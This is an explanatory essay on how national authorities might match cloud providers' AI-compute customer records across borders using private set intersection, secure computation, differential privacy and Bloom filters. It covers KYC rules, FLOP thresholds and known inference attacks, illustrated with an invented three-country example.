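# Matching cloud customer records across borders with privacy-enhancing technologies

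## What the records contain and why states would match them

Cross-border matching of cloud customer records means comparing different countries' lists of who rents large amounts of computing power, to find customers or projects that appear on more than one list. The idea comes from AI regulation. Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips (accelerators), and many rent the chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A government can therefore ask these companies who is training such models.

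A developer can rent cloud computing in three countries, though, and each government sees only its own part. The governments may not want to show each other their customer lists, which hold trade secrets and personal data. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), methods for computing on data while limiting what the participants learn about it, might let them compare the lists anyway. Most practical experience with such comparisons comes from work against money laundering, especially the BIS Innovation Hub's Project Aurora and the reports of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

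A customer record is the information a cloud provider holds on one client, from the client's name to the computing it has rented. A national authority collects these records from providers into a register, and authorities in different countries would then match the records in their registers.

### What a provider knows

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers to work out what customer data these companies already collect. The identity data include names, billing addresses, card and bank details, tax identifiers, the internet addresses and devices from which people log in, and sometimes a government identity document. Customers can fake much of this, but Heim and colleagues judge billing data highly difficult or impossible for them to alter. Providers know which hardware a customer asked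 for and for how many hours because the bill depends on it.

Providers also monitor the health of their machines, which produces data on power consumption and the traffic between computers in a cluster. Some also measure how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise its work in these measurements, though this would probably slow the work down. Providers do not normally see the code, the training data or the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* attributes this to deliberate design, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) cites confidentiality clauses in cloud contracts, which bar providers from looking into a customer's precise activities.

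These records are awkward to match because two authorities would have to compare the names, which are less reliable than the recorded hours.

A law can harden the names somewhat. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) ("KYC" is "know your customer", the term banks use for identity checks) would make providers obtain, before opening an account for a foreign customer:

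- the legal name, and for a company every name under which it does or has done business;
- the address, the country of incorporation, and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- the beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or hold at least 25 per cent of it;
- the means of payment, down to card, account or cryptocurrency wallet numbers;
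- an email address, a telephone number, and the internet addresses used to reach the account, with dates and times.

Providers would also have to verify identities and keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. If a foreign customer's computing job could train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, the provider would have 15 days to report the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of accelerator.

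The identity checks cover only foreign customers, so they exclude any account whose holder and owners are all American. If every country copied that design, each developer would be missing from its own country's register, even though it quite possibly rents the most computing power there. Heim and colleagues suggest extending the checks to domestic developers of the largest models to address domestic risks, and the need for complete records to match is a second reason to do so.

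### From chip-hours to FLOP

Regulators set their thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications of which a training run consists, while providers bill in chip-hours. The conversion is a multiplication:

FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak performance that a chip achieves. In an example from Heim and colleagues, a customer needs about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is 129.6 million chip-hours, or roughly 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per chip-hour. These figures imply a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. They are a rule of thumb, because a provider that assumes a different peak will calculate a different total from the same invoice.

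Heim and colleagues call an estimate of this kind theoretical, because it measures what the customer could have computed with the hardware available to it. Empirical estimates use chip counters, memory traffic, or power draw. They are more accurate but reveal more about the customer's business. Both kinds of estimate give an upper bound on the computation used in any single training run, because a customer may have spread its hours over many jobs.

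### Staying below every threshold

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. Three countries have national authorities A, B and C, and each requires providers to report any customer or training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Their registers hold 50,000, 30,000 and 8,000 records respectively, and cover both domestic and foreign customers. A and B have 120 customers in common, though neither knows it. One developer trains a single model with computing from all three countries. The table shows its use, with chip-hours calculated at the rate given above.

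| Invented example | Records in register | Developer's FLOP | Chip-hours | Chips, if rented for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority A | 50,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 51.8 million | 24,000 |
| Authority B | 30,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 45.4 million | 21,000 |
| Authority C | 8,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 38.9 million | 18,000 |
| Developer's total | | 10.5 × 10²⁵ | 136.1 million | 63,000 |

The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five per cent over the threshold, but the developer has not passed 40 per cent of the threshold in any one place. No authority has made a mistake, and no provider has failed to report anything.

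The developer may not have planned the split, since chips are scarce and a company may rent wherever it finds them. But deliberate splitting resembles a well-known practice in finance, where criminals break one payment into several smaller ones to stay below the amount a bank must report. Heim and colleagues expect AI developers to have similar incentives, and describe a customer who trains part of a model with one provider or account, then moves on to the next.

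Their remedy is to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer with enough chips to reach the threshold in a normal training period then stands out even if it leaves early. This would identify the hypothetical developer if it used 60,000 chips in A for 36 days and then the same number in B and C for shorter periods, but not if it could train in all three countries at once with no more than 24,000 chips in any of them. Detecting that would require someone to add up the figures from all three countries.

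Cryptography cannot resolve a disagreement about how to count compute, and the example deliberately puts the developer only slightly over the threshold to show this. If the three authorities had assumed a utilisation of 32 per cent instead of 34, the same chip-hours would have come to 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would have been under the threshold.

### Which duties exist in late 2026

A customer register needs a legal basis, and in the United States that is still only a proposed rule. The Department of Commerce published the proposal on 29 January 2024 under Executive Order 13984 of 2021, on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, and Executive Order 14110 of 2023, on AI. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place, as Kelly and Saade (2025) point out in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* ("IaaS" is infrastructure as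 a service, the renting of raw computing). The customer-identification part of the proposal therefore still has an executive order behind it, but the part on training runs does not. The rescission also ended a requirement that American developers report their own training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, labels its copy of the U.S. Department of Commerce text, which dates from March 2025, as proposed and not enacted. A later search found neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal, but it did not cover the federal regulatory agenda. Readers who need a definite answer can check the agenda under RIN 0694-AJ35, the number given in the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. This proposal is easy to confuse with a separate draft rule on export permits for AI chips, which was withdrawn in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's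 *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed China, the European Union and the United Kingdom as jurisdictions outside the United States that were attempting to place new reporting duties on AI firms and computing providers. This does not show that such duties exist in 2026, still less that they would produce registers with comparable fields. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further, proposing that governments or an international body require large providers to tie every usage log to a unique user identity. If it existed, such a requirement would make matching far easier.

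The American proposal drew 522 comments, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. One worry was that honest developers would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the checks. For that reason, Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommends delaying the monitoring of training runs until allies have adopted complementary rules. (BIS here is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, not the BIS behind Project Aurora.) The think tank ITIF objects in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing customer information brings new privacy risks for customers.

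Having more countries keep records would help answer the first objection but strengthen the second. Matching without disclosure is attractive because it might answer the first without strengthening the second, although it does nothing about the risk that somebody steals a register from the authority that keeps it.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Answering "Do we share this customer?" requires only identities. In the invented example, A and B share 120 customers. If they exchanged their full registers to find them, A would expose 49,880 customers who are not in B's register, and B would expose 29,880 who are not in A's. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) describes the same problem for financial intelligence units, the state bodies that collect reports of suspicious payments. Two units each hold a list of suspicious entities and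 want to find the overlap without exposing the rest.

Checking whether a customer's combined computing passes the threshold requires identities and FLOP totals, but the result can be a simple yes or no. A no is more informative than a yes. The total is an upper bound on any single training run, so if the records are accurate and complete, a customer whose total is below the threshold cannot have passed it with one model. A customer whose total is above the threshold may only have trained several small models or served a finished model to its users.

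Regulators care most about whether the runs belong together, but the records are least useful for answering that question. The developer may have rented through a subsidiary in B and a reseller in C, in which case the names do not match and answering the other two questions would not reveal the link. The remaining evidence is circumstantial: dates that fit, the same type of accelerator, or data moving between clusters at the right moments. Heim and colleagues note that providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in a run.

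All three questions concern computing that somebody has reported. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses from searching for undeclared ones, and divides the search into accounting for known data centres and finding hidden ones. Matching registers can help check declared uses and account for known data centres. To find hidden data centres, which have no customer records in any register, the paper turns to means such as whistleblowers and national intelligence.

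### The tools in brief

Private set intersection (PSI) lets parties learn which entries their lists share without revealing the others. *Security and Privacy in Big Data Sharing* (2022) describes it as a comparison of encrypted sets, with a variant in which only one side learns the result.

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is more general. It lets the parties compute any function they have agreed on, such as a sum or a comparison with a threshold, and see only the result. Li and colleagues note that a participant can still infer whatever the result reveals.

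Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. For example, a computer could add three encrypted FLOP totals without being able to read them. Li and colleagues treat HE mainly as a component of MPC, though it also works alone when one party holds the data and another does the calculation.

In federated analytics, each party analyses its own data and shares only summaries. Federated learning is the machine-learning form of this, in which the summaries are updates to a common model.

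Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise, which limits what a result reveals about any one record. The noise reduces accuracy, as Kelly and Saade warn, so the method is poorly suited to identifying a developer that is five per cent over a threshold.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor designed to hide code and data from the machine's operator. Heim and colleagues say that Nvidia's H100 and many data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have one, but they cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated using TEEs to check AI workloads in production.

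The protection a cryptographic protocol gives depends on how its participants behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. A malicious party may deviate in any way, such as by sending malformed messages, submitting false inputs or stopping partway through. Protocols that withstand malicious parties are more complex, and Li and colleagues distinguish two guarantees they may offer. Guaranteed output means that a party that quits cannot stop the others from getting the result, and fairness means that a malicious party gets the result only if the honest parties do. Fairness seems more important between rival states, because without it an authority could learn the result first and then disconnect, gaining intelligence that its partners are denied.

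### Has anyone proposed this for cloud records?

The nearest proposal is American and concerns companies. The Commerce proposal would exempt a provider from the identity checks if it ran a good programme against abuse, and membership of a consortium for "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics" would count in its favour. Kelly and Saade considered what such a consortium might look like and recommend federated learning across the providers' systems to spot abnormal accounts, possibly combined with differential privacy and HE. One member of their working group said this was needed because adversaries spread their activity over several clouds, so each provider sees a light workload that is hard to detect.

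Authorities A, B and C face the same difficulty, but a jointly trained model would not solve it for them. Such a model helps each provider recognise likely abuse but does not show whether two providers have the same customer. Kelly and Saade also advise against making government agencies standing members, because the public might see the consortium as a surveillance programme and American constitutional protections might apply. Their working group consisted mainly of cloud providers and Microsoft paid for part of the study, which may have influenced their low opinion of identity checks. That possible bias does not affect their legal point about governments, which applies directly to a scheme run by states.

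A closer technical relative is *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), which describes a protocol for institutions that suspect the same attacker has hit several of them. The protocol finds entries that appear in the logs of at least a set number of institutions, a threshold unrelated to FLOP. An aggregator with no data of its own combines their inputs, and each institution learns only which of its own entries are in the result. States often will not have a neutral third party to fill this role. In one version of the protocol, a participant can act as aggregator, provided that at least one of the separate key holders does not collude with it. With customers in place of log entries, this would be close to finding who appears in the registers of A, B and C.

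Three searches, one of a preprint server and two of the open web, found no proposal or trial that applies PSI or MPC to cloud customer records. This is weak evidence that no such work exists, because none of the searches focused on recent papers and a government that had tried the method might well have kept it secret.

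## Deciding what the answer may reveal

Before settling any technical question, authorities that wanted to try this would have to decide, as a matter of policy, what each of them should know at the end. PSI and MPC hide the inputs and the intermediate steps, but participants receive the full output and can draw inferences from it. Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Output* that such inference does not count as a failure of the protocol. A participant can follow every step honestly and still reconstruct much of the other side's list by choosing its own inputs carefully. Even a protocol that withstands malicious parties does not prevent this, because each participant still chooses its inputs.

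### What each kind of answer tells a state

The table shows what authority A would learn from a single honest run in the invented example, where A has 50,000 records, B has 30,000, and they have 120 customers in common.

| Output (invented example) | What A learns about B's customers | What A learns about B's industry |
|---|---|---|
| List of shared customers, to both | 120 names; also that A's other 49,880 customers are not in B's register | Which of A's firms buy computing in B |
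| The same list, to A only | The same, while B learns no names | The same |
| Count | No names | 120 of B's 30,000 customers also rent in A |
| Sum of the computing B's providers sold to shared customers | No names | How much computing A's customers buy in B |
| Yes or no for one customer against 10²⁶ FLOP | A lower or upper limit on that customer's use in B | Almost nothing |

The list identifies the shared customers, but it also reveals which domestic firms have taken their business abroad and which have not, information a trade ministry would want. Disclosing the list may also break privacy law, because customer records name individual owners. Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, note that disclosing even one person's presence on a list may breach rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

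Giving the list to one side suits an authority with a watchlist. Li and colleagues describe a financial intelligence unit that wants to know which banks serve the entities it suspects. A could likewise submit the names of 30 firms under investigation and learn which of them rent cloud services in B, without telling B whom it suspects. B would be letting another state search its register without seeing which names it searched for, and would probably want the same right in return.

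Officials may find a count or a sum the easiest output to approve because it appears to reveal little. But neither identifies a developer, so they are mainly useful for deciding whether the overlap is large enough to justify a fuller match.

A yes-or-no answer is closer to what regulators need, but it still reveals something about the amount. If A and B test whether the developer's combined computing reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, and A holds 4.0 × 10²⁵, A learns whether B holds at least 6.0 × 10²⁵.

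The authorities can also combine a list with a threshold. An MPC protocol can add up each shared customer's computing and output only the names whose totals pass 10²⁶ FLOP. If the invented developer were the only such customer across the three countries, the authorities would learn one name, and A and B would not learn the other 119 they have in common. This seems the best option for finding split training runs, because the authorities have a reason to discuss every name disclosed.

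The software may reveal more than the output officials choose. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) names three matching protocols, Private-ID, PS3I and Private Join and Compute, that disclose the sizes of the intersection and the union as a side effect. Many protocols also disclose the length of each input list, according to Raguso and colleagues. The length of B's register is a rough measure of the size of B's cloud industry. Officials should therefore approve a written list of everything a participant will see.

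### Getting names and amounts out of modest answers

Suppose A may learn only the count, but wants to know whether a particular chip designer rents computing in B. A can submit the designer's name along with 9,999 invented ones. The count will be 1 if the designer is B's customer and 0 if not. B sees an input of 10,000 entries and has no obvious reason for suspicion.

A can do this efficiently for a longer list of targets by repeatedly halving it. Suppose A has 1,024 names and knows from an earlier count that exactly one of them is in B's register. It submits 512 of them. If the count is 1, the match is among those 512; otherwise, it is among the rest. A then submits half of the names that could still be the match, and repeats this until only one is left, which takes ten runs in total because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Finding all 120 shared customers among A's 50,000 would take roughly 1,100 counts if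 the matches lie at random in the list.

A sum between two parties is worse, because each can subtract its own figure to get the other's exactly. If A enters 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the developer and B enters 3.5 × 10²⁵, both receive 7.5 × 10²⁵. No cryptography can prevent the subtraction, since it uses only the output and the party's own input. With C included, the sum is 10.5 × 10²⁵, and A learns only that B and C hold 6.5 × 10²⁵ between them. But if B tells A its figure, A can work out C's.

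Repeated threshold questions can also reveal B's exact figure. Suppose one unit is 10²³ FLOP, so that the threshold is 1,000 units and B's figure for the developer is 350. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find any whole number from 0 to 1,023. If the first three questions are whether B's figure is at least 512, at least 256 and at least 384, the answers are no, yes and no. The next seven cut-offs are 320, 352, 336, 344, 348, 350 and 351, and the tenth answer leaves only 350.

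Fixing the threshold at 1,000 units does not help if A can vary its own input. When A claims to hold 488 units, the total reaches 1,000 only if B holds at least 512, so A can use the official question to find out whether B holds that many.

Repeating the match also leaks information, even when both authorities submit accurate registers. If A's register has not changed and the count rises from 120 to 121 in a week, one of the customers in A's register has just appeared in B's. If the output is a list, A also sees which one. If that customer is an AI company, the date may reveal when it started a training run. A can also deliberately test whether a particular firm is in B's register by leaving it out of the next match and checking whether the count falls.

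A merged register, which some officials might prefer, shows every customer but not which country supplied the name. Raguso and colleagues show that A can still work out B's full list by running the merge twice. A splits its own list into two halves with no names in common and merges each half with B's register. Any name that appears in both results must come from B, so A has all 30,000 of B's records. The final comparison took less than 0.4 seconds on lists of a million entries.

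Publishing only the size of the merged register is little better. A and B together have 79,880 distinct customers, and subtracting that from the combined length of their lists (50,000 + 30,000) gives the 120 they share. An attacker who doesn't know the length of B's list can find it with three extra runs and then use any attack designed for counts.

### Published attacks on counts

Guo and colleagues were the first to study this leakage in protocols that reveal the size of an intersection. They built a baseline attack and a "feature-aware" one, which uses the fact that some kinds of entry are more likely than others to be on the other list. Across three realistic scenarios, the attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members on average. In a simulation of COVID-19 contact tracing, the feature-aware attack found 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs, 1.5 times as many as the baseline.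 An authority could mount a similar attack by starting with firms that have a subsidiary in the other country.

Jiang, Du and Yan (2023), in *AnonPSI*, studied how much an attacker can learn from a limited number of runs, and found that halving the list is then wasteful. For example, an attacker might have two runs to test eight names, three of which are matches. The first run, on all eight names, shows that there are three matches. Testing four names in the second run reveals the status of 0.57 names on average, while testing only two reveals the status of 0.93. Their algorithm calculates the best split for each combination of list length, number of matches and remaining runs.

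They also attacked protocols that return a count and a sum together. Suppose five of A's customers have used 3, 7, 12, 26 and 40 units of computing in A, and the protocol returns a count of two shared customers and a sum of 47 units. Only 7 and 40 add up to 47, so A has identified both customers in one run. The attack requires A to know the figures being summed. The authorities can avoid it by summing B's figures instead, though A then learns something about sales in B.

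Jiang and colleagues tested the attacks on advertising records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where 4,762 of one brand's 22,615 buyers had clicked on its advertisements. The attack using sums extracted the most information. On Israeli data covering 255,668 people tested for COVID-19, with ten runs a day and only counts as output, their method clearly outperformed that of Guo and colleagues. A third, statistical attack is faster but makes some wrong guesses. On the shopping data, its two error rates were 12 and 16 per cent after ten runs, falling to around 6 per cent each after 50.

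Matches are rarer in cloud registers, which would make them harder to attack because rare matches take many runs to identify. Only 0.24 per cent of A's customers are in B's register, whereas about a fifth of that brand's buyers were on the other list. However, an authority already has a long list of correctly identified targets in its own register, which would make the attack easier.

Each customer record also contains several identifiers, such as a company name, an email address and a telephone number. Meta published a protocol for matching such records, and Raguso and colleagues found that its side effects allow a much stronger attack. An attacker who submits a list of identifiers can learn from a single run which of them appear in the other side's records and which appear together in the same record. In tests on synthetic lists of 5,000 to 15,000 records, reconstructing this information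 took less than a second. The developers acknowledged the leakage and said that no production system currently uses the protocol. Jiang and colleagues call protecting multi-identifier matching an open problem.

### Restricting the questions

The obvious defence is a query budget, which caps the number of runs. Jiang and colleagues cite the example of a limit of 15 public queries a day to a company's database. That limit would be far too high here, because an authority could complete the ten-step search for one match in a day and find all 120 shared customers in a little over ten weeks. Raguso and colleagues advise basing budgets on the smallest number of queries that any attack could need, because the best known attack will improve.

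That limit is easy to calculate for yes-or-no answers. Four questions can divide 1,024 possible values into at most 16 groups, so if each question halves the remaining candidates, A is left with 64. Limiting A to four questions a year about any one customer would keep B's figure fairly vague, although A could combine the answers with other intelligence.

The budget must also account for states working together. In commercial systems an attacker can open several accounts to get around a cap, and among states C could use its own allowance to query on A's behalf. A limit on all queries to B's register is therefore safer than a limit on A's queries alone. However, an honest authority with an urgent case may then find that the budget has already been used up.

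Fixed lists address halving more directly. Raguso and colleagues describe PICS, a framework in which participants publicly commit to their lists and then prove in each run that they used the same ones. A can no longer submit 512 names today and 256 tomorrow. But A could still have put false names in its list at the start, so separate proof that the inputs are real is needed. Even with that proof, attacks that use valid entries remain possible.

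A committed list, though, is out of date as soon as a provider reports a new customer. If the authorities renew their commitments every quarter, a developer that starts a 90-day training run just after one renewal will have finished by about the next renewal. If they renewed every week, they would catch the run sooner, but each side could also follow the other's new customers weekly.

Minimum sizes are the easiest defence to build and probably the weakest. An attacker can meet a minimum length for input lists by adding invented names. Apple has a protocol that returns an intersection size only if it exceeds a set figure, which stops an attacker from testing a name on its own. But suppose the rule suppresses any count of 20 or less, and A knows from press releases of 20 firms that rent in B. If A submits those 20 and its target, a count of 21 confirms that the target rents there too, and a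 suppressed count shows that it doesn't. The rule also suits this field poorly because few companies train the largest models. Two authorities might have only three such customers in common, and the minimum would hide all three.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any result can depend on one record. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two registers D and D′ that differ in a single customer record, and any set S of possible outputs,

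Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one customer changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148, which gives little protection.

For a count, the usual method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks sharply at zero. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the answer. One customer changes a count by 1, so at ε = 1 the scale is 1, and the noise is between −3 and +3 95 per cent of the time. A might therefore receive 118 or 122 instead of 120, which makes no difference to an official who wants to know roughly how far the two markets overlap. If A tries the trick with the 9,999 invented names, however, it must tell 0 from 1 through the same noise, and a cut-off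 halfway between them will give the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time.

Repeating the count weakens the protection, because the ε values of successive runs add up. To keep a total of ε over τ runs, Jiang and colleagues set the scale of the noise to τ/ε. A weekly count for a year with a total ε of 1 would need a scale of 52. On a true count of 120, the noise would then stay within 156 in either direction, again 95 per cent of the time. If the authorities kept the scale at 1 instead and the registers stayed the same, A could average the 52 answers. The average would have a standard deviation of only 0.2, so A could tell 120 from 121 almost every time.

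It also takes work to add noise to a protocol that already exposes the size of the intersection. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* proposes noise that is never negative, so the parties can only pad the true size upwards. Its construction assumes semi-honest parties and does not fit existing protocols for sums and counts that resist malicious parties, which makes it an unwelcome choice for rival states. *Split Count and Share* (2023), by Purcell, Li and a colleague, offers a purpose-built two-party protocol that produces a differentially private estimate of the count. The parties exchange the same amount of data however long their lists are.

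Jiang and colleagues tested their statistical attack against noisy counts, with a budget of 30 runs and ε values of 1, 5 and 10. The noise reduced the number of names they could infer, but their guesses became more accurate again with more runs. Raguso and colleagues conclude from this that the attacks remain effective despite differential privacy.

That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of ε. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) proves that if a record is equally likely to be present or absent, an attacker can guess which with a probability of success of at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). This limit is 73 per cent at ε = 1, 99.3 per cent at ε = 5 and almost 100 per cent at ε = 10, so the guarantee ruled out very little at the two higher settings to begin with.

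The same limit applies to an honest authority that wants a yes or no about one customer. Suppose A checks 1,000 customers at ε = 1 for each answer, and five of them are in B's register. Even with the best possible method, A would correctly flag three or four of the five, along with about 268 of the 995 others. Raising the accuracy to 99 per cent requires an ε of about 4.6, at which the noise no longer hides much. This is unavoidable because differential privacy conceals whether a particular record is present, which is what A wants to know.

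The same pattern holds for amounts of computing. Suppose the authorities cap each customer's contribution at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that at ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 2 × 10²⁶. If the 120 shared customers have used a total of 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the standard deviation of the noise is about 12 per cent of that total, so the published figure is still a useful guide to the market. But the developer's own total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, only 5 × 10²⁴ over the threshold, and with the same noise the answer would fall on the correct side 51 per cent of the time.

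## Making records comparable before they are encrypted

The calculations so far have assumed that A and B recognise a shared customer whenever both hold a record of it. But most matching protocols test only whether two values are exactly equal, and two registers rarely describe a company in the same characters. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in their worked example of PSI by assuming that each person has a unique identification number. Without such a number, the authorities need record linkage, which means deciding whether two different records describe the same entity. They have to prepare for it before encryption, because changing one letter of a name produces a completely different encrypted value.

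Some differences are clerical. The Russian name Северный becomes Severny, Severnyi or Severnyy depending on the transliteration system, and "Ltd" in one register is "Limited" in another. Fields may also be missing because a provider never asked for them.

Subsidiaries are harder to match because the two records name different companies. A developer's subsidiary in B has its own legal name and tax number, and perhaps its own bank account. The authorities must therefore decide whether "the same customer" means the same legal entity or the same corporate group. If they mean the group, each authority has to add the parent company or the owners to its records before matching.

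Cleaning the records doesn't help with resellers, because the provider's record names the reseller and not the firm using the chips. If a reseller operates in both A and B, the match will be correct but misleading, because it combines the computing of all the reseller's clients. Only requiring resellers to report their own customers would fix this.

### From fields to match keys

The simplest way to make records comparable is to use a common identifier. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that companies use in financial reporting, is the same in every country, and its public database also lists many companies' parents. A company registration number also works if both records contain the number from the company's home country. But many companies have no Legal Entity Identifier, and a small foreign customer may give a provider neither number. Requiring providers to collect one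 of these identifiers would probably help more than any of the techniques below.

Where identifiers are missing, the authorities have to choose other fields to match on. Good fields appear in most records and are hard for customers to fake, so billing data is a better choice than email addresses.

The next step is to normalise the fields, or put them into one standard form. Geelhoed and Hoving (2021), in *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations*, describe this step in FCInet, a network through which tax and financial-crime investigators in several countries compare lists of suspects. The software puts names in the same order and letters in the same case, gives dates one format and removes special characters. To match companies, it would also need to drop legal forms such as "Ltd", convert countries to standard codes and apply a single transliteration system. A and B must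 use identical rules, because any difference will lose matches without producing an error message.

Each authority then combines the normalised fields into several match keys per customer, so that one bad field does not prevent a match. Suppose one of the 120 shared customers in the invented example is an Estonian company that A records as "Severny Compute Ltd." and B as "SEVERNYI COMPUTE LIMITED". B has no registration number for it. A's record names the owner as "Jüri Tamm", and B's as "TAMM, Yuri".

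| Match key (invented example) | From A's record | From B's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Country and registration number | EE-12345678 | none | Cannot compare |
| 2. Country and full name | EE-SEVERNY COMPUTE | EE-SEVERNYI COMPUTE | Differ |
| 3. Country, first four letters of name, owner's surname | EE-SEVE-TAMM | EE-SEVE-TAMM | Agree |
| 4. Bank account | 770142 | 770142 | Agree |

Finally, the authorities agree on what counts as a match. They might accept key 1 or key 2 alone, but require keys 3 and 4 to match together, since two companies can share an owner and the start of a name. A protocol that only tests for equality can apply this rule if each authority joins keys 3 and 4 into one longer key. A's 50,000 records then become up to 150,000 entries. The protocol must also hide which entries belong to the same record, or it will leak information as Meta's protocol for several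 identifiers did.

A blank field should produce no key. If 500 of A's records and 300 of B's lacked a registration number and the software treated the blank as a value, it would report 150,000 false matches.

### Why hashing the names is not enough

Officials might consider hashing the keys and exchanging the results. A hash function turns text of any length into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, so A and B could find their shared customers by comparing strings. They wouldn't reveal their other customers to each other, because nobody can feasibly calculate the text from the string.

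However, B can identify companies in A's list without reversing the hashes, by hashing every company name it can find and looking for the results in the list. This is called a dictionary attack. At a billion hashes a second, trying 100 million names takes a tenth of a second.

That rate is, if anything, too low. In benchmarks of the password-cracking program hashcat, one high-end gaming card computes roughly 20 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a common hash function. Even at a million a second, the attack would take less than two minutes. A deliberately slow hash function helps a little. If each hash took a tenth of a second, 100 million names would need 116 days on one processor core, but less than three hours on 1,000 cores, which any state can rent.

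Li and colleagues accordingly treat hashing as a baseline that reduces exposure, and advise combining it with stronger methods where the risks are higher.

A keyed hash mixes a long random number, the key, into the calculation. Someone who has A's list but not the key can no longer test names against it. But A and B must use the same key for their entries to match, so either could test names against the other's list if it obtained a copy. They therefore usually send their hashed lists to a third party that does not have the key, which compares the lists and returns only the agreed output. This protection fails if the third party passes A's list to B, or if B gives the third party the key.

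C would be a poor choice of third party because it needs the key to prepare its own register. The authorities should also change the key for every run. Otherwise the third party could follow a customer's entry from one quarter to the next, even without learning any names. If the states cannot agree on a third party, one of them can hold the key and apply it to the other's entries without seeing them. Many PSI protocols use this technique, called an oblivious pseudorandom function.

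### Bloom filters

Keyed hashes still treat Severny and Severnyi as unrelated. Bloom filters preserve some of the similarity between names, and Schnell and colleagues proposed them for record linkage for this reason, as *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025) recounts. The method has three steps:

1. Cut the name into overlapping pieces. With pieces of two letters, SEVERNY becomes SE, EV, VE, ER, RN and NY.
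2. Start with a row of bits that are all 0. Apply two or more hash functions to each piece. Each function gives a position in the row, and the software sets the bit at that position to 1.
3. Compare two rows by taking twice the number of 1s they have in common and dividing by the total number of 1s in both. This measure, the Dice coefficient, runs from 0 to 1.

Take a row of 20 bits, numbered 0 to 19, and two hash functions. Suppose SE gives positions 3 and 11, EV gives 0 and 7, VE gives 7 and 16, ER gives 5 and 14, RN gives 2 and 11, and NY gives 9 and 19. Two of the positions occur twice, so SEVERNY sets ten bits:

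1011010101 0100101001

SEVERNYI has one more piece, YI. If YI gives positions 5 and 12, only bit 12 is new, so the second row has eleven 1s and shares ten of them with the first. The similarity is 2 × 10 / (10 + 11) = 0.95. An unrelated name, MERIDIAN, might set 13 bits and share four of them with SEVERNY, partly by coincidence, giving a similarity of 0.35. Real filters are much longer, often around a thousand bits, which makes coincidences rarer.

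The authorities then choose a similarity threshold above which two records count as a match. This choice is partly guesswork. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) points out that the right encoding settings depend on properties of the data that the owners have to estimate beforehand.

The similarity that makes Bloom filters useful also helps attackers. Anyone who knows the hash functions and their key can encode 100 million company names and look for the closest rows, so the key holders and the third party must be kept separate, as with keyed hashes. But the third party may be able to attack the filters even without the key. If "TECH" is common in company names, the bits for TE, EC and CH will often be 1 together, and an attacker can compare these frequencies with a public list of companies. *Privacy-Preserving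 Machine Learning for IoT* (2026), a survey of privacy methods for connected devices, reports that attackers have recovered surnames from Bloom filters, and describes attacks that use networks of values that occur together. Such attacks work best when there are few possible values and the attacker has background knowledge.

*Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* treats the risk as less serious because the attacker would need a very similar list in readable form. That requirement offers some protection here, since A's own register contains only 0.4 per cent of B's customers. But company names are public, and a state could use company registers, job advertisements and press releases to guess fairly well who rents computing in B. Hospitals linking patient records rarely face an attacker with those resources.

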